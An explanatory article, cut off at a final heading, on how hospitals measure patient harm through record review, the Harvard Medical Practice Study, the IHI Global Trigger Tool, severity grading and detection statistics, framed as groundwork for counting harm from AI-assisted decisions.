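# Record review, trigger tools and voluntary reporting: how hospitals count patient harm, and what the same method would need for AI-assisted decisions

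## What counts as harm from medical care, and how can a hospital find it?

Medical care sometimes injures patients, as when a blood thinner causes a bleed or a surgical wound becomes infected. Patient safety researchers call these injuries adverse events. Routine ward work doesn't produce a count of them, and most hospitals rely on reports that staff choose to file. The main alternative, record review, finds far more adverse events. Trained readers go through a sample of patient records and look for harm, whether or not anyone reported it.

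According to PSNet's *Measurement of Patient Safety* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety website, there is no single validated way to measure how safe a hospital is overall. A hospital's harm count depends on what it decides to count and who looks for it. The same is true of counts of harm from AI-assisted decisions, meaning decisions that a person makes after seeing an AI system's output, or that the system makes within a human workflow.

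### Injury, error and blame

An influential definition comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed about 30,000 hospital records from New York State. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) counted an injury as an adverse event if it was caused by medical care rather than the patient's disease, and if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Griffin and Resar (2009) use a broader definition in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, a manual for a form of record review that hundreds of hospitals have used. They include any unintended physical injury that care caused or contributed to, if it required extra monitoring, treatment or hospital time, or killed the patient. A rash that clears up after a day of antihistamines counts under the second definition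 but usually not under the first. Two studies can therefore report very different adverse event rates even if they agree on what happened to each patient.

Brennan and colleagues used drug reactions to distinguish injury from bad care. In their example, with some invented detail added here, a woman with pneumonia gets penicillin for the first time. She breaks out in hives, her blood pressure drops, and she stays in hospital two days longer than planned. This is an adverse event because the drug injured her. But there was no error, because penicillin was the right drug and nobody could have known how she would react. Doctors could not have prevented the injury with current medical knowledge.

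A year later she comes back with another infection. Her allergy is now on file, but a doctor orders penicillin without checking, and she has the same reaction. This time her injury is a preventable adverse event, because there was an error and better care would have avoided the harm. Brennan and colleagues would also call it negligent, meaning that the care fell below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

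Now suppose the pharmacist spots the allergy and stops the order. That is a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions of the term vary, so two hospitals could classify the same event differently. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) describes a nurse who brings one patient's pills to the other patient in the room, who notices the mistake and does not take them. PSNet classes this as a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), the US non-profit behind the Global Trigger Tool, defines the term more narrowly. In IHI's *Patient Safety Definitions*, a near miss never reaches the patient, so offering a patient the wrong drug is a "patient safety incident" even if the patient refuses it.

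PSNet defines an error as doing the wrong thing (commission) or failing to do the right thing (omission), where this leads to a bad outcome or has significant potential to. Error is a much wider category than negligence. Leape, Brennan and colleagues (1991), in *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients*, explain the difference with appendicitis. A doctor who misses the diagnosis despite the classic history, typical findings and supportive laboratory tests has made an error and is negligent. A surgeon who operates because of the same signs and finds a healthy appendix has also made a wrong diagnosis, but is not negligent, because the surgeon followed accepted practice. The physicians who reviewed the New York records attributed 58% of the adverse events to management errors and 28% to negligence.

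Preventability is the hardest of these ideas to apply consistently, because it depends on what medicine knows how to prevent at the time. PSNet's example is bloodstream infection from central lines, the catheters that run into large veins. After researchers published a set of precautions that prevents many of these infections, reviewers may have started to judge all of them preventable. A hospital could then record more preventable harm even though its patients fared no worse. Griffin and Resar avoid the problem by telling reviewers not to judge preventability, reasoning that a single innovation could make today's unpreventable event preventable. This keeps the measure stable over time, but the total then includes harm that nobody yet knows how to avoid and some that patients knowingly risked. In the New York data, the most common drug-related injury was bone marrow suppression, a well-known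 effect of chemotherapy.

A middle category, the ameliorable adverse event, covers injuries that better care could not have prevented but could have made much less severe. PSNet describes a patient with newly diagnosed heart failure who goes home on a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, with no blood test planned before a visit four weeks later. Ten days later, the patient arrives in the emergency department with kidney injury and dangerously low potassium, which would have been less severe with an earlier blood test.

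Definitions also differ on whether to count harm from omissions. Griffin and Resar exclude it as far as possible. Their tool counts a brain bleed in a patient taking a blood thinner, but not a stroke that happened because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure. The Harvard reviewers did count harm from missed diagnoses and absent treatment, and they judged about three quarters of it negligent. A tool that excludes omissions will therefore miss much of the harm that people would most want to prevent.

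### How severe the harm was

Most recent studies grade harm on a scale that began as an index of medication errors. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) saw the need for a standard classification in 1996 and last revised its index in October 2022. The index runs from A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error, and B to D cover errors that did no harm, whether or not they reached the patient.

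Griffin and Resar dropped categories A to D because their tool counts only harm. They also removed the references to error from the remaining five categories, so an injury gets a grade whether or not anybody made a mistake. The trigger tool counts only physical injury as harm, while NCC MERP (2022) also includes emotional and psychological impairment.

The right-hand column below comes from *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), which graded 393 adverse events from 795 patient records at three US hospitals.

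| Level | Harm to the patient | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | 227 |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or lengthened one | 133 |
| G | Permanent harm | 11 |
| H | Harm that needed intervention to sustain life | 14 |
| I | Death | 8 |

The woman with the penicillin reaction would be an F because she stayed two extra days. If antihistamines had settled it without a longer stay, she would be an E, and if she had needed a breathing tube, an H. It takes little to qualify as an E, since a change in therapy can count as an intervention under NCC MERP's definitions. About 92% of the events that Classen and colleagues graded were temporary harm, E or F. The Harvard definition would have excluded many of the E's, which is one reason newer studies report much higher rates than older ones. A later letter doesn't always mean more lasting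 damage. A patient who needs resuscitation and then recovers fully is an H, while one who permanently loses kidney function is a G.

### Four ways of finding it

The methods differ in who has to notice the harm and in whether they provide a denominator, which is the number of admissions, patient-days or doses in which an event could have occurred. A hospital needs this number to turn a count of events into a rate.

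**Voluntary incident reports** are forms that staff fill in when they notice something they think is worth reporting. According to PSNet, nurses file most of these reports in hospitals and doctors relatively few. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, adds that the reports tend to focus on error more than on harm. They also have no natural denominator. A hospital can divide the number of reports by its admissions, but the resulting rate rises both when care gets worse and when staff become more willing to report, and a manager can't tell from the rate alone which has happened.

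**Record review.** A trained reviewer, often a nurse, looks for harm by reading the record after the patient has gone home. In many studies, reviewers quickly screen every sampled record, and experts then judge the ones that screen positive. Trigger tools speed up the reading by giving reviewers a fixed list of clues, such as an order for an antidote. Because the records are a sample from a known set of admissions, the method yields a rate, such as events per 100 admissions or per 1,000 patient-days. However, it is slow, and according to PSNet, most hospitals do not use it for routine monitoring. It can also find only harm that somebody wrote down, so Classen and colleagues expected the true rates to be higher than theirs.

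**Indicators from billing codes.** When a patient leaves, the hospital assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures, largely to bill for them. The Patient Safety Indicators, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) first developed more than 20 years ago, are rules for searching those codes for signs of certain preventable harms. Software runs the search, but it can find only what clinicians documented and coders coded. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025) combines several indicators, including those for pressure ulcers, collapsed lungs caused by treatment, fractures from falls in hospital, and bleeding after surgery.

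A strength of these indicators is that each has a defined population of discharges as its denominator. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicators (PSI) Benchmark Data Tables, v2025* (2025) give national comparison rates based on discharges from 2020 to 2022. Their weaknesses are that they cover a short list of harms and that coding varies between hospitals. According to MITRE's *AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators (PSIs)* (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare is moving away from the indicators as its main tool for safety reporting and toward digital, real-time monitoring. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, also suggests collecting data on harm from new technologies, including AI, as a possible future step.

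In **direct observation**, an observer watches care as it happens. For drugs, the observer usually follows a nurse on the medication round, writes down each dose and then compares the notes with the prescriptions, as the systematic review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes. This can catch errors that the nurse doesn't notice. The denominator is the number of doses watched. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues observed 5,137 doses at two Australian children's hospitals and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, none of which had an incident report. They linked 144 of those errors to actual harm. Observation therefore mostly finds errors, and researchers have to identify the injuries separately. It also needs an observer on the ward for every dose, and staff may behave differently when someone is watching, which *Intravenous Medication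 Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* discusses as the Hawthorne effect.

### How good a method is at finding it

Comparisons of these methods often use four statistics, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a hospital uses one method to check 100 patient records, 20 of which actually contain an adverse event.

| | Adverse event | No adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method flags the record | 16 | 8 | 24 |
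| Method does not flag it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of records with an event that the method flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of records without an event that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged records that contain an event, here 16 of 24, or 67%.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the harm is. If a hospital runs the same method, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 1,000 records of which only 20 contain an event, it will find 16 of the 20 but also flag 98 of the 980 clean records. The positive predictive value then falls to 14%. A method that works well on a high-risk ward can therefore give reviewers too many false alarms where harm is rare.

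In practice, nobody knows which 20 records contain an event, so researchers use the most thorough review they can manage as a stand-in for the truth. Classen and colleagues state that no accepted gold standard exists. Many studies therefore report a more limited measure, the capture rate, which is the share of harm events found by record review that the hospital's own systems had also recorded. The capture rate does not account for events that the review itself missed.

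Since record review rests on human judgment, it also matters whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict. The simple measure is how often they agree, but two people who were guessing would agree some of the time too. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The same table can show how kappa is calculated if the rows are now one reviewer's yes and no verdicts and the columns are a second reviewer's. The two agree on 16 + 72 = 88 records, or 88%. The first reviewer says yes to 24% of records and the second to 20%, so by chance both would say yes to 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of them and both would say no to 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.6%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65.

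Correcting for chance can lower the agreement score sharply when reviewers rarely answer yes. Brennan and colleagues had a second team repeat the review of records that had screened positive at two hospitals. The two reviews agreed 89% of the time on whether an adverse event had occurred, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed 93% of the time on negligence, but kappa was only 0.24. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement on negligence, because both reviews answered no for the great majority of records.

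## How did the Harvard Medical Practice Study find injuries in 30,000 records?

The Harvard Medical Practice Study grew out of a dispute over malpractice law. Claims against American doctors and the damages won by patients had both risen over the previous decade, and several states had passed laws to limit them. According to Brennan and colleagues, reformers thought lawsuits did a poor job of compensating injured patients and deterring bad care, while others defended the lawsuits. Neither side had good figures on how often medical care injured patients or how many of those injuries came from negligence. The New York health department and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the study to find out.

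This purpose explains much of the design. A malpractice suit requires an injury, proof that medical care caused it, and proof that the care was substandard, so the reviewers had to assess those three points in that order. The purpose also helps explain the study's narrow definition of an adverse event, since few people sue over minor injuries such as a rash.

The main forerunner was the California Medical Association's Medical Insurance Feasibility Study, which examined 20,864 hospital records from 1974. It looked for "potentially compensable events", roughly equivalent to adverse events, and put their rate at 4.6%. But the California researchers used a convenience sample, meaning records that were easy to get, so they could not safely generalize to the whole state. The economist Patricia Danzon later used their data to estimate that there were ten negligent injuries for every malpractice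 claim. She had only the totals, so she could not tell whether the patients who sued were the ones injured by negligent care.

The Harvard team addressed both problems by drawing a random sample of patients and then looking up whether each had filed a claim. Brennan and colleagues reported the injury rates, and Leape and colleagues described the types of injury and error. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) covered the claims. The Congressional Record reprinted the claims paper in 1995, during a Senate debate on a malpractice amendment.

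### From 31,429 records to 1,133 injuries

The team picked 51 acute-care hospitals in New York State at random and drew 31,429 records of patients discharged in 1984. They took extra records from small, high-risk specialties such as neurosurgery and vascular surgery, because an ordinary random sample would have included too few of those patients. To correct for the extra records, they weighted each record by the number of patients in the state it represented, which averaged about 85.

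Trained nurses and medical-records analysts then screened every record they could find against 18 criteria. They did not have to decide whether care had injured the patient, only whether the record contained a sign that it might have. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals* lists the 18 criteria that Dutch nurses used for the same kind of review in 2005 and 2006. They include:

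- an unplanned readmission
- an unplanned transfer to intensive care
- an unplanned return to the operating room
- an infection acquired in hospital
- a cardiac or respiratory arrest
- an unexpected death
- a letter or note that points to a lawsuit
- any other undesirable outcome

About a quarter of the records met at least one criterion, which was enough to send them on to the physicians. Two physicians, nearly always board-certified internists or surgeons, read each of these records independently. Each decided whether medical care had at least partly caused an injury and scored their confidence on a scale from 0 to 6. If the score was above 1, they also rated the patient's disability and judged whether there had been negligence, again with a confidence score. Before judging negligence, they had to consider how urgent and complex the case was, what other illnesses the patient had, and how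 far doctors agreed on the right treatment.

An injury counted as an adverse event if the scores averaged at least 4, meaning "more likely than not", which is also the usual standard of proof in a civil suit. When the two physicians disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, or about how to describe it, a supervising physician read the record without knowing their verdicts and made a third judgment. According to Localio and colleagues, this happened with 1,808 records, nearly a quarter of those the physicians read.

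| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the sample | 31,429 |
| Records found and screened | 30,195 |
| Records that met at least one criterion | 7,817 |
| Records that physicians reviewed | 7,743 |
| Adverse events identified | 1,278 |
| Adverse events included in the rate | 1,133 |
| Included events due to negligence | 280 |

The physicians did not review 74 of the records that had screened positive. The results are therefore based on the 7,743 records they did review and the 22,378 that had screened negative, a total of 30,121.

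Missing records were a concern because a hospital might be reluctant to hand over the record of a patient who was suing it. The team returned to six hospitals and found 154 of their 326 missing records. Adverse events were less common in these records (2.5%) than in the main sample. However, across all the hospitals, malpractice claims were six times as common among patients whose records turned up late. That difference was based on four claims and was not statistically significant. Localio and colleagues concluded that hospitals might have withheld the records of some, but not many, patients who sued.

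### Why the study counted injuries by when they came to light

The team counted an adverse event if it was discovered during the sampled hospital stay, even if earlier care had caused it. They excluded events that the sampled stay caused but that were discovered later, which reduced the count from 1,278 to 1,133.

| Care that caused the injury | When it came to light | Events | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
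| Sampled stay | Sampled stay | 647 | Yes |
| Earlier hospital stay | Sampled stay | 319 | Yes |
| Earlier outpatient care | Sampled stay | 167 | Yes |
| Sampled stay | Later outpatient care | 78 | No |
| Sampled stay | Later hospital stay | 67 | No |

Brennan and colleagues describe a case that shows how the count could include harm from care outside the hospital. A middle-aged man had rectal bleeding. His doctor examined only part of the lower bowel, found nothing, and kept reassuring him as the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, after losing 14 kg, he went into hospital and learned he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers thought a proper work-up might have found the cancer while it was still curable, and judged the case an adverse event due to negligence.

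The team used this rule because it wanted to estimate how many such injuries occurred in the whole state in a year. Some injuries appear only after the patient has gone home. The reviewers could read about later care at the same hospital but not about visits to a private doctor, so counting injuries by the stay that caused them would have missed many of these. Counting by discovery makes up for this, because injuries that patients brought in from earlier care stand in for those that patients took home undetected. It also prevents double counting, since an injury caused during one stay and discovered during another is counted only in the second.

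The study's headline rate of 3.7% is not the risk that a hospital stay will injure the patient, because about 43% of the included events came from care before the sampled stay. The team's weighted figures for events that the sampled stays themselves caused add up to about 67,900 for the state, or 2.5% of discharges. The true figure must be higher, because this total leaves out injuries that were discovered in places the reviewers couldn't check. The 3.7% is also a poor guide to any one hospital's performance, since some of the injuries found there may have started somewhere else.

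### What the reviewers could miss

Brennan and colleagues report that the screening had a sensitivity of 89%. To test the screeners, a supervisor screened 1% of the records, about 300, again on a blank form, and the team treated the supervisor's answers as correct. The 89% is therefore the share of records flagged by the supervisor that the first screener had also flagged, not the share of all harm that the study found. If the supervisor flagged a quarter of the records, as the screeners did overall, the figure rests on fewer than 80 positive records.

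The test measured whether two people applied the same 18 criteria to the same record in the same way. Both would miss an injury that met none of the criteria or that nobody had written down.

Localio and colleagues estimated from the recheck that about 4.5% of the negative screens were wrong, which would mean that roughly 1,000 more records should have gone to the physicians. If adverse events were as common in those records as in the ones the physicians read, the study missed about 150 events just through the kind of screening error the recheck could detect, compared with the 1,133 it counted.

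Reviewers also often couldn't tell why something had gone wrong. Leape and colleagues give the example of an ectopic pregnancy, one that develops outside the womb, that nobody diagnosed in time. The doctor may not have thought of it, or may have considered it too unlikely to test for. The equipment may have been broken, or the result may never have reached anyone. The patient may have skipped the test, in which case the study would not have called the outcome an adverse event. Most hospital records don't contain enough information to tell these explanations apart, so the method is much better suited to counting injuries than to explaining them.

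### What the study found

After weighting, Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospitalizations involved an adverse event (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 4.2%), or 98,609 adverse events among the 2,671,863 patients discharged in New York in 1984. Negligence accounted for 27,179 of these events, or 27.6%. The unweighted share was 24.7% (280 of 1,133). The California study had found a higher rate of injury but a slightly lower rate of negligent injury, 0.8% of hospitalizations against 1.0% in New York.

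Nearly half of the adverse events followed an operation. The most common types were drug complications (19%), wound infections (14%) and technical complications of surgery (13%). Most patients (57%) recovered within a month, but 2.6% of the events left the patient with a permanent total disability, and 13.6% contributed to a death. Reviewers found negligence more often when the outcome was worse. They attributed 22% of the injuries that healed within a month to negligence, compared with 51% of the deaths.

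The reviewers did not estimate how long patients who died would otherwise have lived. Brennan and colleagues describe a comatose patient on a ventilator with advanced lung cancer, whose lung collapsed when a doctor inserted a central line. The patient might have had only hours or days left, but the study still attributed the death to the injury. The estimate of 13,451 such deaths in New York includes cases like this one as well as deaths of people who might have lived for decades.

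The adverse event rate ranged from 0.6% for newborns to 16.1% in vascular surgery, but the share of these events due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. Vascular surgeons, neurosurgeons and heart surgeons face more lawsuits than most doctors. Brennan and colleagues suggest that this is because of the patients and diseases these surgeons treat, not because the surgeons are less competent.

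### Comparing the injuries with lawsuits

The three papers compared record review with malpractice claims, not with hospitals' own incident reports. New York required insurers and hospitals to report claims to the state, so Localio and colleagues could search a database of 67,900 claims against individual doctors and hospitals. They matched claims to the sampled patients by details such as name, address and age, then checked whether each claim concerned the care under review. They did this after the record review was over, and the physician reviewers knew about a claim only if the patient's record mentioned it.

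The team linked 47 claims to the 30,121 reviewed hospitalizations. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, only 8 had filed a claim. After weighting, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

They also estimated 3,570 claims statewide against 27,179 negligent injuries, or 7.6 injuries per claim. Fewer than 13% of negligently injured patients sued, although that is the ratio of claims to injuries, because the other 39 of the 47 claims came from patients in whose records the study had found no negligent injury. The team could see this only by matching individual patients, and Danzon's California estimate could not have shown it. Issues in Science and Technology's *From Medical Malpractice to Quality Assurance* presents the California and New York studies together as evidence of both too many claims and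 too few.

The study gives stronger evidence that too few injured patients sued than that too many patients sued without cause. Localio and colleagues warn that the 39 claims were not necessarily groundless, because the study required a majority of reviewers to find negligence, while in court a single expert's opinion might be enough. In seven of the 39 cases, one of the two physicians had found negligence. When the team varied their assumptions about missed injuries, the share of negligent injuries that led to a claim stayed between 1.2% and 2.2%. They estimated that about 5,400 New Yorkers a year had serious injuries from clearly negligent care and did not sue, which is more than the total number who did.

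The claims also gave a rough outside check on the screening. In 12 of the 47 records, the screeners had found none of the 18 criteria, even though evidence of legal action was one of them. Five of those 12 patients alleged that a doctor had missed a diagnosis at an outpatient visit before their hospital stay. A claim doesn't prove an injury, so we can't calculate a miss rate from these records. But they suggest that missed diagnoses are harder for screeners to spot in hospital records than, say, a second operation.

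### From New York to "To Err Is Human"

National studies in Australia, the UK, New Zealand and Canada later used the same method, according to *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, the plan for the Dutch review. A second large US study reviewed hospital records from Utah and Colorado. Its data came from 1992 and it was published in 2000, according to AMA (2004), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal. Malpractice was again a central concern, and *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000) used the Utah and Colorado data to examine litigation and other ways of compensating patients.

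These two studies are the source of the best-known statistic in patient safety. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, applied their results to the country's 33.6 million hospital admissions in 1997. It concluded that medical errors kill at least 44,000 and perhaps as many as 98,000 hospital patients a year. Even the lower number exceeded the 43,458 annual deaths from motor vehicle accidents.

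The lower number comes from Utah and Colorado and the higher one from New York. The published New York results are enough to reproduce the higher one:

33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an adverse event × 13.6% of those fatal × 58% due to error ≈ 98,000 deaths

Multiplying the first two factors gives about 1.24 million adverse events, and multiplying that by the third gives about 169,000 deaths. The last factor is the share of all adverse events for which the New York reviewers identified a management error. Using it assumes that errors were as common among the fatal events as among the rest. The calculation also assumes that American hospitals in 1997 were as dangerous as New York's in 1984. It rests on only about 150 deaths, 13.6% of 1,133 adverse events.

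The event rates were fairly close, at 2.9% in Utah and Colorado and 3.7% in New York. That difference alone would have made New York's death estimate about 28% higher, but it was more than twice as high, so most of the gap must come from how often reviewers linked an adverse event to a death and how often they thought better care would have prevented it. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), a check of the Institute's sources, confirmed the range of event rates but found less clear support for the claim that about half of the events were preventable, which became part of a long dispute over the death estimate.

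## How does the Global Trigger Tool work?

The Global Trigger Tool is a quicker form of record review that hospitals can use to find out whether their care is getting safer. The Harvard study needed two physicians for each of 7,743 records, which few hospitals could repeat every month. With the Global Trigger Tool, two reviewers, usually nurses, search a small random sample of records for triggers, which are clues to possible harm. A physician then spends about half an hour every two weeks checking their conclusions.

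### From a hospital computer to a checklist

Hershel Jick, who studied drug safety, introduced the idea of a trigger in 1974. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City later automated the search for triggers. *Computerized surveillance of adverse drug events in hospital patients* (Classen, Pestotnik and colleagues, 1991) describes programs that searched the hospital's information system for signs of drug-related harm, such as an order for an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or a sudden order to stop a drug. Every day the system produced a list of possible cases, and a pharmacist read those patients' records.

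Over 18 months and 36,653 patients, the system found 731 confirmed adverse drug events, while the hospital's traditional methods found nine. The system accepted voluntary reports as well as automatic signals, and staff reported 92 of the 731 events. Classen and colleagues attribute "the other 631" to automatic signals, although 92 and 631 add up to 723, not 731.

The date of the nine events is also uncertain. *Difference between voluntary and computerized identification of adverse drug events*, a table of the hospital's yearly counts, puts them in 1988–89, the year before the surveillance figures begin. This hardly affects the comparison, since the computer found 401 events in its first year. The table also suggests that the hospital acted on what it learned. Reactions in patients with a known allergy to the drug fell from 13 in the first year to none in the next two, and events due to inappropriate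 administration fell from 20 to 1 and then 2. But the total rose to 598 in the second year and was still 529 in the third.

In 1999 IHI began using triggers with manual record review, so hospitals without a computer system like the one at LDS could use them too. The following year it formed a group of 30 physicians, pharmacists, nurses, statisticians and others who wanted to make medication systems ten times safer. To measure their progress, they developed a trigger tool for drug-related harm. IHI made similar tools for intensive care and other areas, and in late 2003 one for the whole hospital. The version on IHI's website is Griffin and Resar's second edition from 2009, which dropped some surgical triggers that had not proved very useful and added several for childbirth.

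### How the reviewers work

Griffin and Resar recommend drawing 10 records at random every two weeks. The patients must be adults who were formally admitted for at least 24 hours, and those who died must have the same chance of selection as everyone else. The sample excludes psychiatric and rehabilitation patients because the tool has no triggers for them. Each record must be closed, with the discharge summary and coding complete. The patient must also have left hospital more than 30 days before the review, because a readmission within 30 days is itself a trigger. For example, a review in December uses records of patients who left in October.

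Twenty records a month are too few to give a precise monthly rate, so the hospital plots the results on a chart and looks for a trend. Griffin and Resar advise against drawing conclusions from fewer than 12 two-week samples, and experienced hospitals recommend 24, which takes a year. Griffin and Resar see little benefit in reviewing more than 40 records a month.

Both reviewers separately search every record for triggers instead of reading it from front to back. They start with the discharge codes and discharge summary, then look through the medication record, laboratory results, orders, operation notes and nursing notes. When they find a trigger, they read only the nearby entries that could explain it. If they find no harm there, they move on to the next trigger.

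Reviewers stop after 20 minutes, however long the record is. Griffin and Resar introduced this limit because reviewers in the first tests tended to choose the shorter, easier records, so the sample was no longer random. But 20 minutes is not enough for the record of a five-week stay, and patients with long stays are probably the ones who suffered the most harm. Griffin and Resar accepted that the tool would miss some events, but they wanted it to miss roughly the same share each time, so that a change in the count would reflect a change in harm.

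Reviewers also count any harm they find without a trigger. Resar, in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, puts this at 20% of the harm they find. To decide whether something is harm, reviewers ask whether they would be happy if it happened to them, whether treatment or the disease caused it, and whether it was an intended result of care, like a surgical scar. If a doctor or nurse wrote that a drug had made the patient confused, reviewers accept this.

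The two reviewers then compare their findings and agree on a list of events. The physician goes over the list with them and has the final say on what counts and how severe it was, but does not normally read the records. This is the main way the tool saves time compared with the Harvard method. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a review by Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), reports that Mevik and colleagues in Norway allowed 20 minutes per record for the first stage of a trigger tool review and needed 6 more for the second. Baker and colleagues in Canada, who used the Harvard method, needed 30 and 32 minutes.

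For each sample, Griffin and Resar allow at least three hours per reviewer and half an hour for the physician, or about 156 hours a year for 240 records. A hospital could cut this time nearly in half by using one reviewer, but Griffin and Resar estimate that one person catches only about 75% of the events.

### What the triggers are

The tool has 53 triggers in six groups, or modules. Reviewers check every record for the Cares triggers, which cover general care, and the Medication triggers. They use each of the other four modules only for patients who had the kind of care it covers. The table gives one example from each module.

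| Module | Triggers | Example | Why it may point to harm | When it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares | 15 | Hemoglobin falls by 25% or more | A blood thinner or an operation may have caused bleeding | The patient's disease caused the fall |
| Medication | 13 | Staff give vitamin K | It counteracts the blood thinner warfarin, so the patient may have bled | A clotting test was abnormal, but the patient did not bleed |
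| Surgical | 11 | The patient goes to intensive care after an operation | Something may have gone wrong during surgery | Intensive care is routine after that operation |
| Intensive care | 4 | The patient develops pneumonia | The patient may have caught it in the hospital | The infection began before admission |
| Perinatal | 8 | Doctors use instruments to deliver the baby | Instruments can bruise or tear the mother | The mother has no injury |
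| Emergency department | 2 | The patient returns within 48 hours | A drug reaction or infection may have followed the first visit | The original illness got worse |

Many triggers are records of staff responding to a problem. For example, when a doctor orders vitamin K for a patient who is bleeding, the order stays in the record even if nobody considers the bleed to be harm or files a report. A trigger tool can therefore find events that voluntary reporting misses.

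A few triggers are harm by definition, such as a severe tear during childbirth, but abnormal laboratory results are not. For example, a blood glucose level below 50 mg/dl counts as harm only if the patient had symptoms, such as dizziness or fainting. Two of the 53 triggers are "other", for harm that doesn't fit anything else on the list.

The list leaves out many possible clues, such as the use of protamine, which reverses the blood thinner heparin. Griffin and Resar kept to triggers for the most frequent and damaging kinds of harm because a complete list would take too long to use. Hospitals can modify the list, and Griffin and Resar argue that this won't disrupt the trend because reviewers count adverse events, not triggers. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the triggers determine where reviewers look during their 20 minutes, and Resar estimates that 80% of the harm they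 find has a trigger.

### From a trigger to a verdict

Suppose a 68-year-old man has a knee replacement and goes home after four days. A reviewer sees in his medication record that he received naloxone on his second night. Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids such as morphine. Griffin and Resar consider its use a likely sign of an adverse event, except in cases of drug abuse or a self-inflicted overdose.

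The reviewer reads in that night's notes that a nurse gave the man morphine at 10 p.m. and again at midnight. By 1 a.m. he was breathing slowly and was hard to wake. He came round within minutes of the naloxone, and a doctor wrote the next morning that the morphine had oversedated him. The reviewer records an adverse event. Both doses may have been appropriate, but the reviewer does not have to decide that.

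The next step is to grade the severity. The man needed treatment, recovered fully and went home on schedule, so this is category E, temporary harm. If he had stopped breathing and needed a ventilator, even for a few hours, it would be category H.

Since many treatments could be called lifesaving, Griffin and Resar suggest using category H only when the patient would die unless treated within about an hour. Antibiotics for an infected wound don't meet this test. Naloxone for a patient who is breathing slowly is harder to classify, and if the reviewers disagreed, the physician would decide.

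Oversedation and transfer to intensive care are also triggers, so the man's record could contain three triggers but only one event.

The same trigger can also be a false alarm. If the man had come to the emergency department after a heroin overdose, he would have received naloxone, but medical care would not have caused the overdose. Or suppose doctors gave naloxone to a drowsy patient who did not wake up, and a scan then showed a stroke. The naloxone would again have been a false alarm, but a stroke in hospital is another trigger, so the reviewer would check whether an operation or a blood thinner had contributed to it.

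### Three ways to report the rate

Now suppose the man with the new knee is one of ten patients in a two-week sample, and that together the ten spent 50 days in hospital. The reviewers find three more events. One woman had a wound infection that prolonged her stay (F) and two days of nausea despite treatment (E). Another man was admitted with a blood clot in his lung after prostate surgery at a different hospital (F). The clot counts because Griffin and Resar want to measure all the harm patients experienced, wherever it began. In their experience, fewer than 10% of events were already present on admission.

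The sample therefore has four adverse events in three patients, and the hospital can report this in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | 4 ÷ 50 × 1,000 | 80 |
| Adverse events per 100 admissions | 4 ÷ 10 × 100 | 40 |
| Share of admissions with an adverse event | 3 ÷ 10 × 100 | 30% |

These are close to the typical results Griffin and Resar give: about 90 events per 1,000 patient-days, 40 events per 100 admissions, and harm in 30% to 35% of admissions.

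A change in care can affect the three measures differently. If better treatment had prevented the woman's nausea, the rates would have fallen to 60 events per 1,000 patient-days and 30 per 100 admissions, but the share of admissions with harm would still have been 30%. If the hospital had sent the ten patients home sooner, after a total of 40 days, and the same four events had occurred, the rate per 1,000 patient-days would have risen to 100 even though nobody suffered more harm. Griffin and Resar recommend patient-days for tracking harm over time, but a hospital that is shortening its stays should also track the rate per 100 admissions.

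Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis has used the tool since October 2003. Its harm rate was over 90 events per 1,000 patient-days in 2004, then 29.1 in 2005 and 20.5 in 2007. Griffin and Resar present this as a reduction in harm and credit the hospital's stable review team for the consistent measurements. The drop is large, but there was no comparison group, and even a stable team can become more lenient over the years. In 2008 the rate rose by half, to 31. The hospital attributed this to events that happened before admission, so the rise apparently had little to do with its own care. Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to keep these events in the total but also to show them separately.

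They also warn against using the tool to compare hospitals. Reviewers vary in skill, and each team sets some of its own rules, such as how much vomiting counts as harm.

### The price of counting only harm

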